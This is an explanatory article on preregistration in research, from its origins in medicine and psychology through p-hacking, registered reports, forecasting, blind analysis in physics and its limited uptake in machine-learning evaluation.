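# Preregistration in AI evaluation research: origins, standard practice and differences from psychology

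## What preregistration is and where it came from

Preregistration is the practice of recording, before a study's results exist, what the researchers predict, how they will run the study and how they will analyze the data. They file the record with a registry, which stores it with a date. Medical researchers adopted the practice first, psychologists and other social scientists followed in the 2010s, and some researchers now preregister tests of AI systems. Readers can compare the dated record with the finished paper to see which results come from tests the researchers had committed to and which they found by looking through the data.

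An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Suppose a team wants to know how much chemistry a language model knows. They collect 500 questions and put each one into a prompt, the text that instructs the model. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks the outputs, and the marks add up to a score, say 71%. The team might then claim that this model knows more chemistry than the one before it. Someone chose every part of this process, and another reasonable prompt or a stricter grader might have produced 64% or 78%. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the model, the wording of the prompt, the settings and the treatment of refused answers among the choices that can change a result.

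### Choices, chance and false positives

In *False-Positive Psychology*, the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which groups to compare and which other variables to adjust for. Most of these choices have several defensible answers. In about 30 articles that measured reaction times, they found that some researchers discarded the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others discarded anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can pick any of them and defend it afterwards.

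This freedom causes harm when researchers combine it with the usual test of statistical significance. The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that assumption is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05. So even when there is no effect, one test in twenty will produce a significant result by chance, which is called a false positive.

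Now suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests, and in all 20 the null hypothesis is true. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, and the chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

A researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if no real effect exists. Readers who know about all 20 tests can correct for this by requiring each one to meet a stricter threshold (0.05 divided by 20, or 0.0025), which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%. They can't make that correction if they see one significant result and never learn of the other 19 tests. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) explains that a p-value below .05 means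 something very different if it came from the only test than if it came from one of 20, 200 or 2,000.

Real analyses of a single dataset overlap, so false positives pile up more slowly than in the calculation. Simmons and colleagues measured how much more slowly by simulating thousands of experiments in which no effect existed. In one scenario the researcher had two moderately correlated outcomes and could test either one or their average. Three independent tests would give a false positive 14% of the time. These three gave one 9.5% of the time. Other freedoms did similar damage:

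| What the simulated researcher was free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 gave nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three groups, or not | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Four ordinary freedoms, none of them scandalous, bring the researcher almost to the 64% of the 20 independent tests.

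P-hacking means trying different choices in collecting and analyzing data until one yields a significant result, and then reporting that one. Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it with a real experiment and an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Students heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. A short write-up, which met the reporting standards of the time, described 20 students and an adjustment for their fathers' ages. It reported that the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). Simmons and colleagues then published the full version, which disclosed that they had tested 34 students and dropped a third group, which had listened to a children's song. They had also collected a dozen measures, including political orientation and the square root of 100, and had checked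 the results after every ten or so participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the effect was far from significant (p = .33).

Researchers can p-hack without intending to deceive anyone. The same three authors, signing their blog post as Joe, Leif and Uri (2017), later wrote in *How To Properly Preregister A Study* that accusing someone of p-hacking means accusing them of imperfect planning. The problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, if the data suggested that test and different data would have led them to exclude other people or adjust for something else. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. A stricter threshold doesn't solve it, because nobody can count the tests the researcher would have run on different data.

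Researchers can also fit the hypothesis to the results. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for hypothesizing after the results are known. The researcher sees a pattern, thinks of an explanation, and writes the paper as though the explanation had come first. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment "will improve health", measures five health outcomes, finds that one improved, and decides that this one was the relevant test. The reasoning is circular because the researcher uses the same data to form the hypothesis and to confirm it. Researchers often do this sincerely. Hindsight bias makes outcomes look more predictable once people know them, and Nosek and colleagues point out that researchers can honestly misremember what they set out to study.

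Preregistration rests on a distinction between confirmatory and exploratory analysis. Confirmatory analysis tests a claim that the researcher fixed in advance, while exploratory analysis looks through data for claims to test later. Science needs both. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*, a guide from the nonprofit that runs the largest general registry, explains that a confirmatory study should above all avoid false positives, while an exploratory one should avoid missing something real. A researcher cannot use the same data both to find a claim and to test it. One solution is to split the data at random, explore one part and save the other for the test, much as machine-learning researchers keep a held-out test set. Researchers who preregister can still explore freely, but they cannot present exploratory results as confirmatory.

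### From medicine to psychology

The argument for preregistration is older than the practice. In 1956 the Dutch psychologist Adrianus de Groot published an article that appeared in English only decades later, as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (De Groot, 2014). De Groot wrote that researchers may run statistical tests while exploring, as long as they realize that such tests have no value as evidence. The translators think de Groot may have been among the first psychologists to call explicitly for registering an experiment and its analysis plan. According to Zwaan (2014), the translators found only two citations of the original article in nearly 60 years.

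Parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic powers, began using preregistration before the rest of psychology, perhaps because its researchers could expect disbelief whatever they found. In 1975 Martin Johnson proposed in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* that authors submit a paper complete except for the data and that the editor promise to publish it whatever the outcome. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe the resulting scheme as a prototype of a format that mainstream psychology adopted much later.

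Medicine adopted registration to address a different problem, unpublished trials. These worried doctors and systematic reviewers more than how researchers analyzed a given trial. If companies and journals publish only the trials in which a drug works, the published record will favor the drug even when every paper is sound. A public list of all trials begun would at least show how many results were missing. A 1997 US law called for such a list, but only for trials on serious and life-threatening diseases, and it provided neither money nor enforcement. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000.

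Journals did more than the law to get trials registered. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for failing to reveal trial results that suggested certain antidepressants might be harmful. Soon afterwards the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes editors of the leading medical journals, announced that from July 2005 its members would consider a trial for publication only if it was registered. Congress added penalties in 2007. ClinicalTrials.gov now holds more than half a million entries, Vaccaro notes. An entry does not always include an analysis plan, however, so investigators can register a trial properly and still have plenty of room to choose among analyses.

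Psychology began to adopt preregistration after 2011. That year, a leading journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show future events influencing people in the present, investigators found that the psychologist Diederik Stapel had repeatedly fabricated data, and "False-Positive Psychology", the article with the Beatles experiment, appeared. "False-Positive Psychology" asked researchers to decide in advance when to stop collecting data and to disclose every measure, condition and exclusion, but it did not yet recommend preregistration. It also suggested at least 20 participants per group.

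Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) examined how empirical papers in three psychology journals had used their advice. Of the 23 papers that cited the advice on disclosure, only four did so to say that they had disclosed everything. Papers most often cited the advice to justify a sample of just over 20 people per group, which Simmons and his colleagues by then considered far too small. The three had also come to support preregistration, for two reasons. Readers can check a plan filed in advance, whereas they have to take later disclosure on trust. A plan also protects a researcher who makes an unusual but sensible choice, such as adjusting for father's age, from the suspicion of having chosen it after seeing the data.

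Evidence of a problem grew in 2015, when a large group called the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat a set of published psychology experiments. According to Vaccaro, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because it can miss a real effect by chance. But one would expect effects to shrink this much across a whole set of studies if journals and authors had been selecting results that were strong by chance.

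The tools for preregistration appeared over the same years. The Open Science Framework (OSF), an online service for storing research plans and materials, opened in 2012. The psychologist Brian Nosek and others founded the Center for Open Science to run it the following year. Also in 2013, the journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before there are any data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn opened AsPredicted, a deliberately minimal registry, in December 2015, and more than 1,000 people completed a form there in its first year. The 2018 journal paper by Nosek and colleagues became a standard statement of the case for preregistration. They call the theoretical argument strong but say that experimental evidence of better reproducibility was still lacking. The section "Whether preregistration makes results more reliable" covers that question.

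OSF held almost 300,000 registrations by 2026, as Nosek reports in the Center for Open Science's *OSF changes*. The Center has since cut back the service for lack of money. OSF stops accepting new project workspaces on November 16, 2026, but preregistration continues as before, according to the Center's *OSF is Changing*.

### What psychologists file

The shortest widely used preregistration form is the one on AsPredicted. Authors answer eight questions, and the site turns the answers into a dated one-page document. Each answer fixes a choice that the authors could otherwise make after seeing the data.

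| Subject of the question | What the answer settles |
|---|---|
| 1. Data already collected | Whether results could have shaped the plan |
| 2. Main question or hypothesis | What the study is about |
| 3. Key outcome and how the authors will measure it | Which of several measures counts |
| 4. Number and nature of the conditions | Which groups the paper must account for |
| 5. Exact analyses of the main question | The test, the adjustments, any transformation of the data |
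| 6. Outliers and exclusions | Whose data the authors will leave out |
| 7. Sample size, or the rule that determines it | When data collection stops |
| 8. Anything else | Secondary analyses, extra variables, oddities |

A form filled in honestly before the Beatles experiment would have undermined its result. Line 4 would have listed the children's song, line 5 would have shown whether the analysis would adjust for father's age, and line 7 would have given the planned number of students.

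The version in *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* offers three answers to the first question: no data yet; some data, which is marked as discouraged; and "it's complicated", which requires researchers to explain under question 8 why readers should accept the plan anyway. The second question does not require a prediction. Joe and colleagues regard the planned analysis as the critical part, and remark that AsPlanned might have been a more accurate name for the site. A team can ask whether a treatment works without predicting the answer, and still commit fully to a plan for finding out.

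Precision matters more than length. "We will exclude participants who are distracted" lets researchers decide later who was distracted. Joe and colleagues prefer a rule such as excluding anyone who fails at least two of three comprehension checks. They would cut any sentence from a plan if leaving it out would not make a skeptical reader more suspicious of p-hacking. That includes literature reviews and lists of exploratory ideas.

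A plan can also contain choices, provided it states the rule for making them. Checking the results midway and stopping when they look good normally inflates false positives, but it is legitimate if the researchers commit in advance to a schedule and a stricter threshold. Uri, Joe and Leif (2015), in *AsPredicted*, give the example of collecting up to 60 observations per group in batches of 20 and stopping early only if p falls below .022. A plan may also name one test for data that follow a normal distribution and another for data that do not. Nosek and colleagues call this a decision tree. They warn that an author could write p-hacking into the tree, for example by listing exclusion rules to try until one gives p < .05, although readers would be able to see this.

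OSF lets authors register a document of any format and length, or fill in one of several templates, including the AsPredicted questions. The Center for Open Science asks for enough detail that a reader could repeat the study's methods, which is much more than AsPredicted's one page. It also asks authors to report every planned analysis, including those that found nothing. A paper that plans 100 tests and discusses only the five significant ones misleads its readers, even though all 100 were in the plan. A more detailed plan leaves fewer gaps to exploit, but fewer people will read it closely enough to notice a departure from it.

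OSF's guidance is also more elaborate about data that already exist. The authors state which of four situations applies:

- nobody has collected the data yet
- the data exist, but no human has observed them
- other people have seen them, but the authors have had no access
- the authors have access, but have not analyzed them for this question

In the last three cases, they must also explain what has kept the results from influencing the plan. Readers have to take more on trust with each case down the list, and the Center concedes that a plan does little to prevent bias when the people writing it already know the data very well.

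Authors usually file a preregistration just before data collection begins. They can also file before a new round of collection, including one that a journal's reviewers have requested, or before analyzing an existing dataset. Plans often change after filing. The section "Which changes to a registered plan are allowed" covers the rules.

The registries differ most in who can see a plan. On OSF, authors either publish it at once or embargo it for up to four years, after which it becomes public. They can withdraw a plan, but a public notice of the withdrawal remains. An AsPredicted plan stays private until its authors release it, possibly forever, though they can show reviewers an anonymous copy. ZBW's *AsPredicted* points out that the site also has no searchable directory. The privacy protects researchers who fear that a rival will take their idea. It also means that the plan for a failed study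 may never become public, so AsPredicted does little about the problem that led medicine to build registries.

### Registered reports

An ordinary preregistration doesn't require anyone else to read the plan before the study begins. A registered report adds peer review of the plan at that stage and a journal's promise to publish the study.

The review has two stages. At Stage 1, the authors submit an introduction, methods and analysis plan, along with any results from a pilot (a small trial run). Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the design can answer it. They can ask for changes, such as a larger sample or a better control group, before the study is run. The editor then rejects the plan, requests revisions or grants in-principle acceptance. This is a commitment to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the authors follow the plan and meet basic quality standards.

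The authors collect their data only after that. At Stage 2 they submit the full paper, and the reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan, disclosed and justified any departures, and drew conclusions that follow from the results. Authors may add exploratory analyses if they label them as such. The journal cannot reject the paper because the effect did not appear, but it can reject it for other reasons, for instance if a check built into the experiment shows that the procedure did not work.

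In a registered report, the plan restrains the authors from p-hacking, and acceptance before the results are known keeps the journal from favoring positive ones. Authors also lose much of their motive to p-hack, since a null result will be published too. The format spread from *Cortex* to more than 200 journals by 2019. *Nature* began publishing registered reports in 2023 and announced in 2026 that it would extend them to all its fields.

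Stage 1 delays data collection, which cannot start until the review is over, and authors cannot know beforehand how long that will take. Some organizations now let authors book a slot so that reviewers are ready on the day the plan arrives.

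## Registered predictions, hypotheses and tests in other sciences

Researchers can register predictions, hypotheses or tests, and registering one does not register the others. A prediction is a statement of what the result will be, often with a probability. A hypothesis is a claim about how the world works, from which certain results should follow. A test is a procedure with a rule for deciding whether the outcome is a pass or a fail.

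Take the team with the 500 chemistry questions, now waiting for a new version of its language model. Before it arrives, three members each file a record:

- Ruth writes that the new model has a 70% chance of scoring above 75%. She gives no reason.
- Omar writes that models learn chemistry mainly from research papers, so a model trained on more papers should know more chemistry. He names no score and no procedure.
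- Lena lists the prompt, the settings and the grader, and writes that she will call the new model better only if it beats the old one by at least four points. She has no view on whether it will.

Readers can see from Ruth's record how surprising the result was to one informed person, and after fifty such forecasts they will know how far to trust her. Omar's record shows that his explanation came before the result, so he cannot have been HARKing. But he never said what result would count against his explanation, so he can probably fit it to any score. Lena's record shows that she did not choose the prompt or the threshold to suit the scores, but it doesn't explain the scores.

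Social scientists have built a service for collecting predictions, economists write long plans around hypotheses, and physicists have spent decades working out how to specify a test in advance.

### Forecasting a study's results

In psychology, the person who registers a prediction is usually the person running the study. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed routinely collecting predictions from other people as well. Readers often say a finding was obvious, which nobody can check without a record of what people expected. Forecasts also give null results a better chance of publication. Researchers normally compare a result with the assumption of no effect, so a null result seems uninformative unless there is a record that experts expected a large effect.

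The three economists also wanted to learn who forecasts well. They imagine a team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but a sample large enough to test only three. If the team had recorded its members' past forecasts, it could give more weight to the members who had been accurate and drop the ideas least likely to work.

They later built the Social Science Prediction Platform, which by June 2026 listed 150 studies, 442 active forecasters and 76,313 predictions. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters, mostly other academics, predict the results. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms*, researchers can wait to read the forecasts until they have their own results, or read them earlier and add a measurement where forecasters disagree. The platform also records when it collected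 the forecasts. BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting* recommends this record to researchers who need to show that the forecasts came before the results.

Forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform are informative but too optimistic. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated how well treatments would work, though the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the study's own field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), 208 experts forecast how much 15 treatments would motivate people to work at a task, and the average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones.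 Researchers therefore gain more from averaging many forecasts than from asking one expert, and they should probably shrink the average toward zero before relying on it.

Researchers can score a forecast of an effect's size by its distance from the result. For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasters usually state a probability, and a common measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

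Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Scorers average this over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose two people forecast whether each of four treatments will work:

| Treatment | Did it work? | Careful forecaster | Score | Bold forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| C | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
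| Average | | | 0.125 | | 0.25 |

Both forecasters favored the correct outcome on A, B and C and the wrong one on D. The bold forecaster's score was twice as bad because of one confident mistake, and it equaled the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 0.5 every time. Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7 and 0.25 by exaggerating to 0.9. A good score on easy questions means little, so comparisons between forecasters need to use the same questions.

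Stanford's AI Measurement Science group applied this scoring to AI systems in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took entries from September 1 to November 30, 2026. Each team submitted a program that received a description of an AI system and a benchmark question. The program returned the probability that the system had answered correctly, without running the system on the question. The organizers computed a separate Brier score for each system. They defined a system as one model with one version of the surrounding software and one setting for how much it reasons, so the same model in two tools counted as two systems.

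The answers already existed when the teams made their predictions, but the predictions were genuine because the organizers had never released the answers, as with a held-out test set. Teams received a score for each submission and could try again, but the organizers scored each one on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded answers, which made it harder to tune a program to particular answers. The contest also didn't require hypotheses, since a program can accurately forecast a model's mistakes even if its developers don't know why the model makes them.

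### Rival theories that register opposed predictions

Predictions are more useful for judging a theory when a rival theory implies the opposite. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and record what each side expects before they collect the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out such a plan for two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a network of neurons acts on itself, and its proponents place that network mainly at the back of the brain.

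*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. For 34 of these people, they used electrodes inside the skull. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed the data.

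| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a decoder read what the person sees? | In prefrontal cortex too | Best at the back; the front adds nothing | Category (such as face or object) in both; orientation reliably only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | A short burst at the front when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | No second burst at the front; lasting activity at the back, but not for orientation |
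| Which areas synchronize? | The front with specialized visual areas, briefly | Specialized with early visual areas, throughout | The registered measure supported neither |

The most damaging result for the workspace theory was the absence of the second burst of activity. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pattern. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method was able to detect it. Integrated information theory met the registered criterion on the second question, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed activity that lasted as long as the image. It failed on synchronization, which is more central to the theory.

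The plan mattered most for the third question. After the registered measure supported neither side, the researchers tried another way of measuring connections between brain areas and got results that fit the workspace theory. Without a plan, a supporter could have presented that analysis as the test. Ferrante and colleagues labeled it exploratory and warned that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

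The collaboration also shows how loosely a prediction can be connected to a hypothesis. Neither theory's mathematical core could be tested directly, so the experiment tested each side's claim about where in the brain consciousness is located. Proponents can abandon that claim and keep the core. To limit this, the two sides registered in advance how they would interpret each outcome and how much weight it would carry, but this did not produce agreement. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner, and, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes, supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Readers still know which predictions failed and can tell a reinterpretation from a prediction.

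### Pre-analysis plans in economics and political science

Economists and political scientists usually register hypotheses along with a detailed plan for analyzing the data, called a pre-analysis plan. The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomized trials in 2013. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments on politics and governance, set up another, whose registrations later moved to OSF. The pre-analysis plan is optional on the American Economic Association's registry, so a registered trial may not have one.

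These plans tend to be far longer than an AsPredicted form because the experiments are large. A development program may affect incomes, schooling, health and local politics, and researchers may measure dozens of outcomes for each. In a 2012 study of a program meant to make village institutions in Sierra Leone more democratic, Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel grouped their outcomes under hypotheses in advance and tested each group as a whole. The program brought economic benefits but no lasting change in the institutions. The researchers then showed that by picking outcomes freely, they could have reported either that the program improved institutions or that it harmed them.

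In "Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans" (2015), the economist Benjamin Olken listed what such a plan might contain: much the same items as the AsPredicted form, plus any subgroups to analyze separately. Olken thought the case for plans was strongest when a sponsor has an interest in the result. The main drawback is the effort of foreseeing everything. If the right analysis depends on ten things that could each turn out in two ways, a complete plan needs 1,024 branches. A simpler plan will omit the analysis that the researchers would have chosen had they thought of it. Long plans are also tedious to compare with the finished paper. Clemens and Mahajan have begun to study whether AI could do this in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (2026). The section "Whether preregistration makes results more reliable" covers how well plans prevent p-hacking.

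Like an AsPredicted form, a pre-analysis plan need not commit its authors to a claim. *Pre-analysis Plan: AI vs Human Monitoring*, on the economists' registry, describes an online experiment on how people work when an AI or a human evaluates them. It opens with five research questions. One is "What is the effect of payments on intrinsic motivation and performance?", which includes no prediction of the effect. Another, about the mechanisms behind the effects, is even less specific, because almost any finding would answer it. Readers cannot treat the results as confirming something the authors believed beforehand.

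Economists often use data that someone else has already collected, such as censuses and tax records, so they need a way to show that they had not seen the relevant results when they planned their analysis. Sometimes they can specify the analysis before the data are released, as David Neumark did with the employment data that would show the effects of the US minimum wage increases of 1996 and 1997. In other cases, an agency controls access to the records and can confirm when it provided them. For a public dataset that hundreds of people have downloaded, authors can offer little more than their word. Even those who have never opened the file may have read papers based on it and learned which hypotheses are likely to succeed.

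### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists use a different method, called blind analysis, when the data already exist. They hide the part of the data that would reveal the result and settle every step of the procedure while working with the rest. Only then do they look at the result, a step they call "unblinding".

Particle physicists adopted blinding to counter a bias that often works in the opposite direction from p-hacking, pulling results toward accepted theory. A physicist whose result disagrees with the theory may keep finding and fixing bugs until the disagreement disappears. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* attributes the bias to stopping at that point instead of when all the likely bugs are gone. It cites measurements from two particle colliders that agreed with each other and with theory far more closely than their stated margins of error would predict.

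*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces blind analysis to a group's claim to have found free quarks (the constituents of protons, existing on their own). The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that the group had corrected the data in several ways and decided which runs to accept, and he suggested a blind analysis. The group published no further results on free quarks.

Physicists hide different information for different measurements. When they measure a single quantity, software can add a secret number to the final value and remove it once the analysis is complete. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) points out that this does not work for significance tests. Physicists searching for a new particle instead hide the range of data where it should appear, and set their selection rules using simulations or neighboring data. *A note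 on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) gives the Higgs boson search as the classic example, in which physicists formally approved the selection procedures before examining the results in that range. A team can also look at a small early portion of the data, tune the analysis on it, and leave that portion out of the final result.

The STAR collaboration, which studies collisions between atomic nuclei, needed something more elaborate. It was looking for the chiral magnetic effect, an electric current that a magnetic field may induce in the matter such collisions create. The physicists compared collisions of ruthenium nuclei with collisions of zirconium nuclei. Both nuclei have 96 protons and neutrons in total, but ruthenium has four more protons and therefore produces a stronger magnetic field. Everything else was supposed to be nearly equal, so a difference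 in the signal, which they expected to be only about 3%, would reveal the effect. Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data*, describe the procedure, which the collaboration accepted before taking the data:

1. Analysts received files in which collisions of both kinds were mixed together. They checked the data, tuned their programs and stored the code in a repository.
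2. They then received unmixed files, each from one half-hour run, with the identity of the nucleus disguised. At this stage they could only correct for changes in the detector between runs, and adjust the code to follow from those corrections.
3. They stored the final code and ran it, unchanged, on the fully labeled data.

Experts who needed to know which nucleus was in use, for instance to calibrate the detector, did not take part in the blind analysis. The team also rehearsed the whole procedure on collisions of gold nuclei.

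The rehearsed, frozen test found no sign of the effect. It also found that the backgrounds, the ordinary processes that imitate the signal, differed between the two nuclei, as Zhao and Ma (2022) explain in *Search for the chiral magnetic effect in collisions between two isobars*. The comparison had assumed they were the same. Blinding kept the analysts' wishes from influencing the result, but it could not correct this wrong assumption in the design. Zhao and Ma's simulations suggest that a weak effect would be hard to detect in these collisions, so the result does not rule one out.

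The Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, measures how galaxies cluster and how gravity distorts their images, and uses both to estimate properties of the universe such as its density of matter. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) describes three blinds, which hid the true results from the team until the analysis had passed preset checks. The first multiplied the measured distortions by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The second altered the summary statistics to match a universe with different properties, while keeping them consistent with one another. For the third, the team ran the full calculation without displaying the estimates, and revealed them only if a measure of how well the model fitted the data exceeded 0.01.

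Several checks failed at that last stage. The problem was in one of the six groups of foreground galaxies, which the team had sorted by distance. The researchers reviewed most of their software and repeated the blind calculation three times without finding the cause. They then dropped every measurement involving that group, passed all the checks, and unblinded. They made this decision without knowing which way it would move the answer, which should ease the suspicion that discarding a sixth of the foreground sample would normally raise. They found afterwards that it had made no meaningful difference. Under an ordinary preregistration, the team would have had to foresee the problem or report a deviation.

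Physicists also have an unwritten rule for mistakes they discover after unblinding. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, they should change nothing before publication unless people would think them stupid not to. The paper's example of an exception is a search for dark matter in which every candidate appeared at midnight on the first Saturday of the month. The Dark Energy Survey team found a software error after submitting their paper. They calculated that it had shifted their main estimates by less than a fiftieth of the margin of error, disclosed it, and kept the original numbers.

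Blinding works only if nobody sees the real result early, even by accident. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (2024), written for another galaxy survey, lists three requirements: the blinding must leave the data fit for checking, be hard for the analysts to reverse, and affect only the quantities of interest. The second is difficult to guarantee when similar data are public. *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025) acknowledges that its analysts could have undone their blind by comparing their data with the Dark Energy Survey's, but says this is unlikely, partly because the team was small. Blinding also slows the work down. The BABAR particle physics collaboration had reservations at first, but *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* reports that blinding became the standard method there, and that internal reviewers often examined an analysis and asked for changes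 while the result was still hidden.

### Registered reports in software engineering

Software engineering researchers use registered reports, in which outside reviewers assess a study's design. The format reached the field in 2020, at a conference on mining software repositories. *Registered Reports in Software Engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023) found it established at three conferences by 2023. The 2026 software maintenance conference, ICSME, has a registered reports track to prevent HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) and to give authors early feedback on a design, according to its *Call for Registrations*.

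OSF's registration templates do not yet fit software engineering well. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (Bett, Baldassare and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a list of 37 items that software engineers are supposed to report for a controlled experiment, including the programs or documents that participants work on and the tasks they perform. One template covered many of the items, but none covered all of them.

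Massacci (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, would go much further and replace the field's standard conference paper. Reviewers would judge a proposal before anyone had results, as in a registered report. The following year anyone, including the proposer, could submit a short report of having carried it out. A stranger to the proposer could therefore run the test, and someone with no attachment to an idea has less reason to defend it against unfavourable results. The obvious difficulty is finding people willing to spend months on another person's proposal, although Massacci would give proposals and reports equal standing.

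Computer scientists disagree about how much of their work suits registration. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) think it is likely to be valuable for controlled experiments and benchmarks of a system's performance, but less clearly valuable for design work, where the aim changes as the researchers learn. One of them, Miriah Meyer, argues that it could harm design research by imposing the standards of hypothesis testing on it. As a playful demonstration, the group registered the exact prompts they would use to have a language model summarize their panel discussion, without a hypothesis or prediction. They later added one sentence to a prompt, reported the change, and judged the resulting summary clearly insufficient because it left out important arguments.

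### Precise predictions with vague tests

Ruth's forecast about the chemistry model gave a 70% probability and a threshold of 75%, but she did not name a prompt. Suppose the new model scores 73% with a plain prompt and 78% with one that tells it to reason step by step. Her Brier score would be 0.49 with the first prompt and 0.09 with the second, so whoever chooses the prompt afterwards decides whether she was right.

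A similar gap appears in a second adversarial collaboration on consciousness, which concerns the blind spot, the patch in each eye's field of view where the retina has no receptors. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to ask people to judge distances, areas and curves near it. Integrated information theory predicts that space there should seem distorted, and perhaps smaller. Active inference, a rival theory, predicts that judgments should become less consistent but not shift. A third theory, neurorepresentationalism, allows either no major distortion or a modest one, which the protocol defines as one that reaches "a modestly significant p-value".

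That definition gives no number, and a p-value is the wrong measure because it depends on sample size as well as effect size. The researchers plan to test 32 people per experiment. A slight shrinkage of perceived space might give p = .04 with 32 people and p < .001 with 300, so the same distortion would count as modest in one study and stronger in the other. A threshold in units of perceived distance would avoid this. The protocol does include simulated results for each theory, which readers can compare with the data, and both laboratories and the leading proponents of all three theories must agree to any amendment.

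When a plan has such a gap, readers can apply every reasonable version of the test. If the prediction succeeds under all of them, the gap doesn't affect the conclusion. If the result depends on which version is used, the prediction has neither passed nor failed, however exact its wording. The researchers can still fill the gap while the results are hidden, preferably by letting someone with no stake in the outcome choose the rule.

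## Attempts to bring preregistration into machine learning, 2019 to 2023

Machine-learning researchers long did without preregistration, partly because they had another safeguard, the held-out test set. A model with millions of adjustable values can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, because it has picked up accidents of those examples along with the real pattern. To detect this problem, called overfitting, researchers split their data into three parts. They train candidate models on the training set and compare them on the validation set, repeating both steps as often as they like. They then score the chosen model on the test set, which they are supposed to do only once.

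As a further protection, many benchmarks have an organizer who publishes the training data, chooses the metric (the formula that turns answers into a score) and keeps the test answers secret, so competing teams can only submit predictions. The teams therefore don't control the outcome measure, the sample size or the exclusions, which take up much of an AsPredicted form.

### What a held-out test set leaves open

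A test set used once gives an honest estimate of how well a particular model will do on new examples from the same source. It gives no information about how the researchers came to report that model, on that test, with that metric. They can still choose:

- the benchmark, by running several and reporting the ones that went well
- the baseline, meaning the older method that the new one has to beat, which researchers often tune less carefully than their own
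- the metric, when no organizer has fixed it
- the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training, so that the same code can score differently with each seed
- which runs to report and which to treat as failed attempts

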